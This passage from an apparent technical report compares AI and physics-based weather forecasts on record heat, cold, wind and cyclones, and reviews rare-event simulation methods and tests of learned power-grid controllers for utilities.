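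The table also includes a third forecaster, who gives a 50% chance of 42°C and a 50% chance of 35°C on four days, including both record days, and predicts 35°C on the rest. The squared errors for those four days use the average of the two temperatures, 38.5°C, as the prediction.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, record days only | Mean squared error, all days | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days |
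|---|---|---|---|
| 42°C every day | 0 | 48.02 | 1.96 |
| 35°C every day | 49 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 50% chance of 42°C on four days | 12.25 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The third forecaster is the most useful to a grid operator and has the best score on both measures that cover all days. The threshold-weighted CRPS is also a "proper" score, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is proper because the threshold is set from past records before anyone knows the outcome.

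A forecast can get a good threshold-weighted score mostly by correctly giving extremes a low probability on ordinary days, so an operator also needs to know how the forecast did when records were broken.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways. Zhongwei Zhang also led the April study. The researchers compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on records set in 2022. Aurora, like the other two AI models, gives a single forecast. The researchers started all four models from the same weather data and checked them against the same data.

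HRES generally scored best when only the records that occurred were counted, as it had in April. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. HRES did not consistently beat the AI models on a threshold-weighted CRPS, calculated after a statistical correction for each model's usual errors.

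The reason is clear from how often each model missed a record and how often its record forecasts were wrong, over lead times from one to ten days:

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts wrong | Cold records missed | Cold forecasts wrong | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
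| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

A utility can use these rates to choose between the models. For every 1,000 cold records, HRES would miss 487 and give 432 false alarms, while Aurora would miss 647 and give 101. HRES catches 160 more records but gives 331 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. For a grid operator, the ratio is probably much higher, since a false alarm leaves some plants idle and a miss can lead to blackouts. The threshold-weighted squared error, by contrast, weights a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

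The comparison assumes that the utility acts on each forecast without adjusting it. If its meteorologists know that Aurora's forecasts are usually too mild in severe cold, they can issue a warning when Aurora forecasts a temperature within a degree or two of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Most of the difference in scores came from forecasting extremes too often or too rarely, and a correction can reduce that error.

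In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested such a correction on forecasts for 2020. They turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts from the same model. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they considered. However, they fitted the corrections to the same year they used for scoring, so the results show what each model could achieve with an ideal correction. In a more realistic test with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of conditions, but both models generally fell further short of their ideal-correction results at more extreme thresholds.

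### AI ensembles and record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to comparing HRES, a single physics-based run, with an AI model trained to forecast an average. A single run can reach or overshoot a record, while an average is almost always milder. When heat records occurred, HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. That average would also look poor on the April study's main test, even though it comes from a physics-based model.

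Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and Google DeepMind's earlier WeatherGen, on forecasts of 2022 heat records over land up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In these cases, some members may still have forecast a record, but none forecast one as hot as the one that occurred. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

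The probabilities from WeatherNext 2 were also close to the actual frequency of records. Records happened about 3% less often than its three-day forecasts implied, and 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's three-day forecasts implied.

Weather services rarely issue a physics-based ensemble without correcting it, though. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple standard correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every ensemble member fell to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often and still had a worse Brier score than WeatherNext 2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, the correction improved this score for records by 14%, while WeatherNext 2 improved it by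 24%. A utility that already buys corrected physics-based forecasts would therefore gain less from switching to WeatherNext 2 than the comparison with the uncorrected ensemble suggests.

The AI results were less impressive when compared with thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of heat records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. One likely reason for these misses is that a station measures a single spot, while each forecast covers a grid cell up to 28 km across. The station figures matter more than the grid-cell ones to a utility forecasting demand in a particular city.

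### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI ensembles perform worse relative to ECMWF's ensemble as the weather moves further beyond the record. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's for 2022, raising the threshold in steps up to two standard deviations beyond the old record. The standard deviation here measures how much the extreme for a given calendar month usually varies from year to year.

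For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the temperature threshold rose. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS, which scores probability forecasts with emphasis on values above a threshold, was 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at the highest threshold. If the AI models had a hard ceiling on the temperatures they could forecast, their advantage should have shrunk. But only 28 heat readings in the year passed the highest threshold, and neighboring ones may have come from the same heat wave.

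Much of the gain also came from times when no record occurred. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat beyond the highest threshold about eight times as often as it happened, and the score penalizes those false alarms heavily. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but they don't show that the AI model forecasts the worst heat more accurately.

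The evidence for cold is more encouraging. WeatherNext 2 was 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record and 42% better at the highest threshold. This time it also did better on the extreme readings themselves. On the 203 readings that passed the highest threshold, its average threshold-weighted CRPS was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The other three AI ensembles also outperformed the physics-based ensemble at a two-day lead time, though their advantage shrank as the cold got more extreme.

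Cold may still be a particular problem for some AI models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures how quickly a forecast's shortfall grows as the temperature becomes more extreme. In forecasts made five days ahead, the shortfall grew roughly two to five times as fast for cold events, including the Texas freeze, as for heat waves. AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, had almost no such shortfall in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave. The differences between models depended more on how developers had trained them than on the type of network, so a buyer learns little from knowing only that a product uses AI.

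For wind, the AI advantage shrank at higher thresholds. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, but at the highest threshold, two of those three were nearly 5% worse than it ten days ahead. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, was worse than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold.

### Which data count as the truth

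A forecast's score also depends on what researchers compare it with. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, while HRES starts from the HRES analysis, ECMWF's more detailed estimate of current conditions. ERA5 and the HRES analysis both combine measurements with a physics-based model, but they often differ on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

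The choice of reference dataset can reverse the result. Against the HRES analysis, both AI ensembles in that study beat the physics-based one. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, when it is night over most land. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had extra training on the HRES analysis, and an AI model tends to reproduce the biases of its training data. The station measurements help here because neither AI model trained on them directly, although both reference datasets use them.

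In its main comparison, the April study checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the HRES analysis. This is standard practice and avoids penalizing a model for differing from data it never used, but it means the tests differed slightly. Zhang and colleagues also compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, checking all three against the HRES analysis, and HRES still performed better.

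Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid and varied the reference data. In forecasts made two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference for every model, but HRES beat all three when the reference was its own analysis. HRES predicted the strength of observed wind records better than the AI models with every combination of data. The temperature result in the April study therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference, and the wind result depends on it less.

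### Removing strong storms from the training data

None of these comparisons shows what an AI model would do if its training data contained no similar event. A local heat record in France may resemble a heat wave in Spain that the model learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, an AI model that gives a single forecast, after removing every moment at which the data showed a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or stronger. They then tested it on 20 storms of about Category 5, the strongest class.

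The retrained model failed on the 20 storms. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and these all fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The training data contained nothing in the tropics below 988 hPa, and the model's typical forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than anything in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, with no indication that anything was wrong.

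Sun and colleagues ruled out the smaller training set as the cause. They trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong storms kept, and it forecast the 20 storms about as well as the version trained on all the data. All three versions had similar accuracy on ordinary global weather, so a buyer who looked only at the usual scores could not have told which one would fail.

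The training data still included low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were more useful. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model forecast 3 of 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the version trained on all the data, and it had some skill on the others. This suggests that a utility can worry less about an unprecedented local event if the training data contain physically similar events from elsewhere.

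The experiment covers one fairly old model and one type of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same limitation, but nobody has yet shown this for a large AI ensemble. They retrained the model 25 times, and each run took about seven days on four high-end graphics processors. Newer models need much more computing power to train, so only a developer with a large computing budget could run the same test on a product like WeatherNext 2.

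Newer AI ensembles that did train on strong storms forecast storm tracks well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score for location. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak for most of the forecast period, and the spread among its members did not properly reflect the uncertainty. An operator could reasonably use such a model to decide where to send repair crews, but should be more cautious about using it to judge whether transmission towers will survive the wind. The test included only storms that occurred, so it could not count false alarms.

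### What each result covers

| Study | AI models | Physics-based model | Weather and years | Reference data | Result for extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | HRES | Heat, cold, wind; 2018 and 2020 | ERA5 for AI, HRES analysis for HRES; HRES analysis for all in a second test | HRES ahead |
| Biegert and colleagues, June | The same three, after correction | HRES | Temperature, wind, pressure, rain; 2020 | Mainly ERA5 | AI mostly ahead |
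| Biegert and colleagues, October | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora | HRES | Heat, cold, wind; 2022 | HRES analysis | Depends on the score |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen | ECMWF ensemble | Heat; 2022 | HRES analysis, ERA5, stations | AI ahead, but mixed against ERA5 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Four AI ensembles | ECMWF ensemble | Heat, cold, wind; 2022 | ERA5, HRES analysis | AI ahead on heat and cold against ERA5; wind mixed |
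| Chalumeau and colleagues | FGN, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 | ECMWF ensemble | Tropical cyclones; 2021–2023 and 2025 | Observed tracks, ERA5, HRES analysis | AI ahead on location, too weak on peak wind |

The finding that single AI forecasts are too mild in record-breaking weather is well supported. It appears in three different years, and the later papers mostly dispute its cause. Whether the cause is a failure to extrapolate or training that favors the average, a utility that feeds such a forecast directly into its demand model should expect to underestimate demand on the worst days.

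The claim that AI cannot forecast beyond past records looks too strong. AI ensembles did better than an uncorrected physics-based ensemble on record heat, and the station data support this. But both studies behind that conclusion use 2022 data and include WeatherNext 2, so they are not fully independent. ECMWF has also increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022. Only one of the two studies provides evidence on cold. For wind, there is still good reason to prefer a physics-based forecast, or at least to check against one.

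None of the studies measures errors in electricity demand forecasts. The test year 2022 includes Winter Storm Elliott, but scores averaged over all the world's land do not show how useful any of these models would have been to PJM that week.

### What a grid operator should ask for

An operator should ask for probabilities, not just a single temperature. Suppose starting extra plants for a day costs $500,000 and a shortage costs $20 million. Starting them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage is above 2.5%. If two members of a 50-member ensemble reach a temperature cold enough to cause a shortage, the chance is about 4% and the operator should start the plants. A single forecast close to the average would not show this risk, and neither would an ensemble in which no member gets that cold.

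The supplier should report results separately for cold, heat and wind at the weather stations that the utility's demand model uses. For each, the utility needs the numbers of misses and false alarms, the size of the errors when extremes occurred, and a threshold-weighted score over all days, with the threshold fixed in advance. For cold on the invented grid, that threshold could be −8°C, as in the demand tests, and each cold spell should again count as one event.

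The test should score all the competing forecasts against the same reference data, using the version of each forecast that the utility would receive. Comparing a finished AI product with a raw physics-based ensemble would be misleading if the utility's current supplier already corrects its forecasts.

Until such results exist for its own region, a utility has good reason to keep both AI and physics-based forecasts. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release about the April study, Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk applications, and the researchers recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. The October papers weaken some of the evidence for this advice, but it still holds because the two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes.

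The operator should also ask when each model's training data end. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, would be a fair test of that version, unlike Winter Storm Uri, which occurred in February 2021, within the training period.

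## Simulating rare events that the historical record lacks

A utility with only four severe storms on record can simulate thousands more. For the invented grid, each run would generate a winter day's weather, calculate the resulting demand, give the forecaster only the data available the day before, and check whether demand exceeded the forecast by more than 3,000 MW. The simulated weather can be colder than any on record. But dangerous days are as rare in a realistic simulation as in real life, so engineers have developed several methods for producing them with less computation.

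### Why plain random simulation is expensive

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws conditions at random, as often as they occur in reality, and counts the share of runs that fail. If the true failure probability is p, the typical error after n runs, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

For small p this is close to 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. Showing only that the probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, by the 3/p rule for real trials. *Monte Carlo & Rare Events*, a tutorial by Rubino and Tuffin (2009), starts from the inefficiency of estimating p this way and teaches faster methods.

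The forecaster's target of one failing day in ten years is less demanding. Estimating a probability of 1 in 3,650 to within 10% takes about 365,000 simulated days. The forecaster could process them in about ten hours, at a tenth of a second each, but simulating the weather for those days would take one computer almost seven years if a physics-based model needed ten minutes per day.

### Importance sampling

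Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the real probability of conditions x, and q(x) their probability in the simulation. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in those conditions and 0 if it does not. After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is a weight. If a type of night is 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failure on such a night counts as 1/500 of a failure.

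Suppose one night in 1,000 is severely cold, and the forecaster fails on half of those nights and on no others, so its true failure probability is 0.0005. Plain simulation of 10,000 nights would produce about five failures, with a typical error of 45%. If engineers instead make half of the simulated nights severely cold, they get about 2,500 failures and weight each one by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 2,500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 0.0005, with a typical error below 2%.

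Without the weights, the same runs would suggest that the forecaster fails on a quarter of all nights. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in the NASA slides *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities may be misleading if engineers speed up the process that leads to failure.

A poor choice of q can make the estimate less accurate than one from plain simulation. Suppose the forecaster also fails on mild nights with violent wind, which are one night in 1,000 in reality but only one in 100,000 in the simulation. The true failure probability is now 0.0015. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 runs include no such night, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0005, a third of the true value, with a misleadingly small calculated error. If one such night appears, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.0105, seven times the true value. The estimate is correct when averaged over many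 sets of 10,000 runs, but a utility will probably run only one set.

Engineers therefore need to know roughly where the failures are before they choose q. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine the search for failures with the estimation of their probability. They fit a statistical model that takes little compute to run to the simulation results so far and use it to choose which conditions to simulate next. They then apply importance sampling to estimate the failure probability over the whole operating domain.

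### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Engineers might start 1,000 simulated days and watch how far demand rises above the forecast. They discard the days on which the gap never reaches 500 MW and copy the rest until there are 1,000 again. Each copy continues with different random weather. The engineers repeat this in steps of 500 MW, up to 3,000 MW.

If a tenth of the runs pass each of the six stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in all, many of them partial, the typical error is about 23%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million runs of plain simulation. These figures assume that the stages are statistically independent. In practice, many of the later runs descend from the same few earlier runs, so the error is larger.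 *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes subset simulation, a related method for engineering reliability that generates new cases near the runs that pass each stage.

The result also depends on how engineers measure progress toward failure. A cold front still 1,000 km away has not yet raised demand, so a rule based on the current gap between supply and demand might discard the runs that are heading toward failure.

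### Simulating heat waves with return periods of thousands of years

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated rare, week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, which was partly funded by the French grid operator RTE. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and trained an AI emulator, a fast neural-network imitation of PlaSim, on 100 years of its output. They then started 400 PlaSim simulations on July 2 and paused them at intervals so the emulator could forecast how hot each was likely to become by August 1. At each pause, they copied simulations with hotter forecasts and ended others.

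PlaSim takes little enough computation that the researchers could check the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations. The table uses return periods, the average time between events at least as severe as a given one.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Splitting guided by the AI emulator, 400 runs | Accurate for return periods up to 50,000 years |
| Plain simulation, 400 runs | Accurate up to about 50 years |
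| Splitting guided by current temperature | Levels off beyond about 100 years |
| AI emulator alone, 50,000 runs | Biased even for events expected every few decades |
| Statistical extrapolation from 400 plain runs | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times as wide |

In the third row, splitting guided by current temperature falsely suggested that heat waves have an upper limit. A utility that relied on this result would have planned for too little demand.

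For a heat wave expected once in 10,000 years, guidance from the emulator generally reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 100. The gain in precision for probability estimates over France was smaller, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues held the climate constant and did not test how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones. The experiment shows that the method can find rare heat waves in PlaSim, but the real return period of such a heat wave could be very different.

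### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a system fails. Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest way it could fail. Lee (2018) presents it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop:

1. The search software chooses a disturbance, such as a line failure or a jump in demand.
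2. The simulator applies it and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed.
4. The search software receives a reward based on both, and uses it to choose better disturbances next time.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking, and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The search therefore favors more likely failures. Suppose a battery controller causes a blackout if three lines fail in the same hour (1 in 1 billion), or if one line fails (1 in 1,000) just before an unusual jump in demand (1 in 100). The second sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so an engineer should fix that failure first.

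The overall probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure sequence. If that sequence had a probability of one in 100,000 and the controller had 500 other ways to fail, each with a probability of one in a million, the others would together be 50 times as likely. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that the system is safe, because it may not have covered the conditions that cause them.

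Lee used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely near mid-air collisions. He also describes a differential version that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. This would suit the utility whose vendor updates its forecaster every week. Engineers could search for plausible days on which the new version fails and the old one does not, instead of repeating the entire test.

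### Turning Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy

A search can also produce the weather itself. Hurricane Sandy devastated the US East Coast in 2012 after an unusual westward turn. Hurricane Fiona followed a more typical path north to Canada in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent Fiona to where Sandy came ashore.

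Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves physical equations and corrects the results with a neural network. The software calculated how a small change in each starting value would alter the pressure at the target, used the result to adjust the values slightly, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this 1,000 times, with a penalty that kept the starting conditions close to the real ones.

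The altered Fiona turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, 21 hPa below Sandy's 940. In the unaltered forecast, the storm was near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes, altered in the same way, also became stronger than Sandy, at 922 to 936 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting conditions came close to the altered Fiona's position or strength.

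A utility could use such a storm to test whether its forecasts, crews and backup supplies would cope, but not to calculate a failure rate, because the method doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. The storm's severity also depends partly on the chosen strength of the penalty. With a penalty five times as strong, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. The air in the trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons over Virginia had measured at that time of year since the early 1960s, which suggests that 919 hPa is near the edge of what is plausible.

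The model's grid cells are also about 300 km wide, too large to represent a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast was far too weak, since the real Fiona's central pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa for most of those two days. The same technique may be more useful for heat waves, which cover larger areas. Hakim and Agrawal cite Whittaker and Di Luca, who used it to produce a version of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave 3.7°C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary forecasts.

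### The risk of testing AI with AI

If an AI weather model generates the storms used to test another AI model, both may have the same gaps because they learned from the same data. Most AI weather models learned from ERA5, as did NeuralGCM's neural network. For example, the model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong tropical cyclones would generate only weak ones, and a second model with the same gap would pass a test that used them.

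The opposite error is also possible, because a search that changes thousands of starting values may exploit a flaw in the neural network and produce a storm that the real atmosphere could not. Hakim and Agrawal checked for this by running the altered Fiona in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, each with a separately trained network. The storm came ashore in nearly the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa. This agreement is only partly reassuring because all three versions learned from the same data. Running the storm in a detailed physics-based model would be a stronger check, which they leave to future work.

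Lancelin and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using their AI emulator only to choose which simulations to copy, while a physics-based model produces all the weather. A poor emulator would waste computing time, but the correction for copying would still keep the probabilities right on average. The same emulator gave biased results when it produced the weather by itself. This is a good reason to use AI to search for dangerous conditions and a physics-based model to confirm them.

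Testing the demand forecaster requires demand figures as well as realistic weather, and a simulated storm has no record of demand. If the engineers calculated demand with a statistical model fitted to the same ten mild winters as the forecaster, that model would also leave out the heat pumps' backup elements, and the forecaster would pass at −18°C despite the same omission. They would get a more independent figure by calculating demand from the heat that buildings lose, the number of heat pumps and the temperature at which the backup elements switch on.

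### Grid controllers in the 2020 contest

Simulation is even more important for AI that controls equipment. Engineers can test a forecaster on past days, but the record does not show what would have happened if a controller had opened a different switch. Researchers have therefore tested learned controllers mostly in Grid2Op, a simulator built by RTE, and in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests held between 2019 and 2023.

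*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the main 2020 contest. Each controller had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. It could reroute power by changing connections at substations, which costs almost nothing, or change the output of power plants, which is expensive. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, it disconnected, which could overload others. The run ended as soon as any customer demand went unmet.

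In the robustness track, a program called the opponent also cut heavily loaded lines at random times. The score was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also saving money. The winner averaged 59.26, compared with about 25 for the organizers' rule-based system. In 9 of the 24 weeks, no controller lasted to the end. Almost all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was high.

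In a second track, the test grids had different shares of renewable power from those in training. The winner scored 51.06, but a rule-based program that tried 200 preselected actions in simulation came second with 49.32. All seven weeks that no controller completed had high shares of renewables, some slightly beyond the range in the training data.

Training controllers on failures appears to help. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) found that controllers trained against line cuts beat one trained without them, even in a contest where no opponent cut lines. Different teams had built the controllers, so training may not be the only reason. *PowRL* (2022) reported later tests on the 2020 contest data, in which only the PowRL controller survived a December week with one of the strongest attacks.

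### Results from 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers now do very well on the smallest contest grid, which has 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested a controller that simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, an approach adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. It survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week run, compared with 91.8% for the best controller trained with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and 10.5% for a baseline that took no action.

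Even 98.43% is far below the reliability of a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of four-week periods would end in a blackout, or about four in ten years. Grid planners allow one day of shortage in that time. Zetto and colleagues also used the best point from each of four training runs, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. They describe no opponent that cuts lines.

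Results are much worse on larger grids where lines fail at random. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested standard learning methods in *RL2Grid*, and Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) tested teams of controllers that each manage part of a grid in *MARL2GRID-TR*.

| Test | Substations | Random line failures | Doing nothing | Best learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues, rerouting | 14 | None described | 10.5% | 98.4% |
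| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025, rerouting | 14 | No | Not compared | 99% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025, rerouting | 36 | Yes | Not compared | 29% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025, rerouting | 118 | Yes | Not compared | 28% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2026, rerouting | 14 | No | 18% | 79% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2026, changing power output | 118 | Yes | 29% | 67% |

Each percentage is the average share of a run that a controller survived. The 2025 tests on larger grids limited training to 48 hours, so more computing might improve the results. Grid size and line failures also change together, so the table cannot show how much of the decline each one causes. In the last test, reconnecting lines whenever possible survived 34% of a run on average, and one of the three learned controllers did worse than doing nothing, at 25%.

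Buyers should insist on a good baseline, such as a "greedy" controller, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. In the experiments in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the greedy controller consistently kept the grid running better than a standard PPO controller did, and better than taking no action. Zetto and colleagues do not include it in their comparison.

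A controller can also complete a run despite dangerous overloads. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained simpler models to copy a PPO controller. The copies completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the original. In one completed run, however, a copy briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. A utility would want to know about every such overload, as well as the number of blackouts.

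The length of the test and the type of disturbance also matter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) limits each run to 200 steps, less than 17 hours, so even perfect survival would be weak evidence that a controller could operate for a month. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), random errors in a controller's input data reduced its survival time on the 14-substation grid by only about 5%, which is useful evidence about faulty data but not about the loss of a line.

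Random line failures are also a weaker test than N-1, the rule real operators follow, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. For any given moment, checking every line on the 118-substation grid takes only 186 simulations, and checking every pair takes 17,205, so engineers can check all of these cases instead of sampling them at random. A search for the most likely failures becomes useful for groups of three, because checking every group would take more than a million simulations.

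### From the simulator to a physical test grid

Even a thorough test in Grid2Op leaves out much of a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the simulator omits very fast electrical changes and the detailed behavior of protective equipment, and that its demand and generation data are synthetic. Engineers can cover some of these gaps by moving tests from software to real equipment in steps.

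| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Bad decisions across millions of conditions | Effects missing from the model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, crashes and garbled messages in real devices | Errors in the simulated grid; very rare failures |
| Physical test grid | How real breakers, transformers and relays react | Effects that appear only on a full-size grid or in a regional storm |
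| Shadow operation on the real grid | Mistakes on live data | What would happen if the AI's commands took effect |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated grid through the same wires and messages it would use in service. A battery controller that performs perfectly in software might respond two seconds late on its actual processor, or read kilowatts as megawatts. The simulation has to run in real time, so one test bench can complete at most 8,760 hour-long scenarios a year, far too few to estimate a probability of one in a million.

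Engineers should therefore use the slower steps for the most dangerous cases that software has already found. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) applies this idea within software, using failures from a faster, less detailed simulator to start the search in a more detailed one.

A physical test grid can expose damage that a coarse simulator would miss. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers so that it reconnected out of step with the grid. The harmful forces acted within fractions of a second, while Grid2Op calculates the state of the grid at five-minute intervals. But a test grid does not supply a city, and its operators cannot create an ice storm when they need one for a test.

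In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and records what it would do, while people or existing software stay in control. Marchesini and colleagues recommend it before wider use. It is the only step in the table that uses the full grid, but like the historical record, it can lack rare events, since a year of shadow operation may not include a single severe storm.

### Failures that nobody imagined

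The main objection to simulating rare events is that a simulator includes only the failures its makers thought of. Suppose a simulator has 100 equal power plants, each with a 5% chance of being out of service, and treats their failures as independent. The chance of losing 23 or more at once is then less than one in a billion. Yet PJM lost about 23% of its capacity in Winter Storm Elliott, because the same cold hit all its plants together. Importance sampling would have calculated the simulator's probability efficiently, but the result would still have been wrong because the failures were not independent.

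Software can search a grid's million possible groups of three failed lines, so engineers don't have to imagine each combination themselves. They do have to include every relevant component in the simulator. If it has no heat pumps, the search cannot show the effect of the pumps' backup heating elements.

Engineers can also learn the disturbances from data instead of relying on experts to list them. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes both approaches. Data can contain patterns that experts missed, such as plants that tend to fail together. But a model trained on data from mild winters may not capture what happens at −18°C.

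A more convincing reply is to test the simulator on past surprises. Engineers could build it using only what was known before Winter Storm Elliott, then check whether it ever produces a cold spell in which a fifth of the plants fail. If it doesn't, they should look for what it lacks before they trust its other probabilities. This check only covers surprises that have already happened somewhere.

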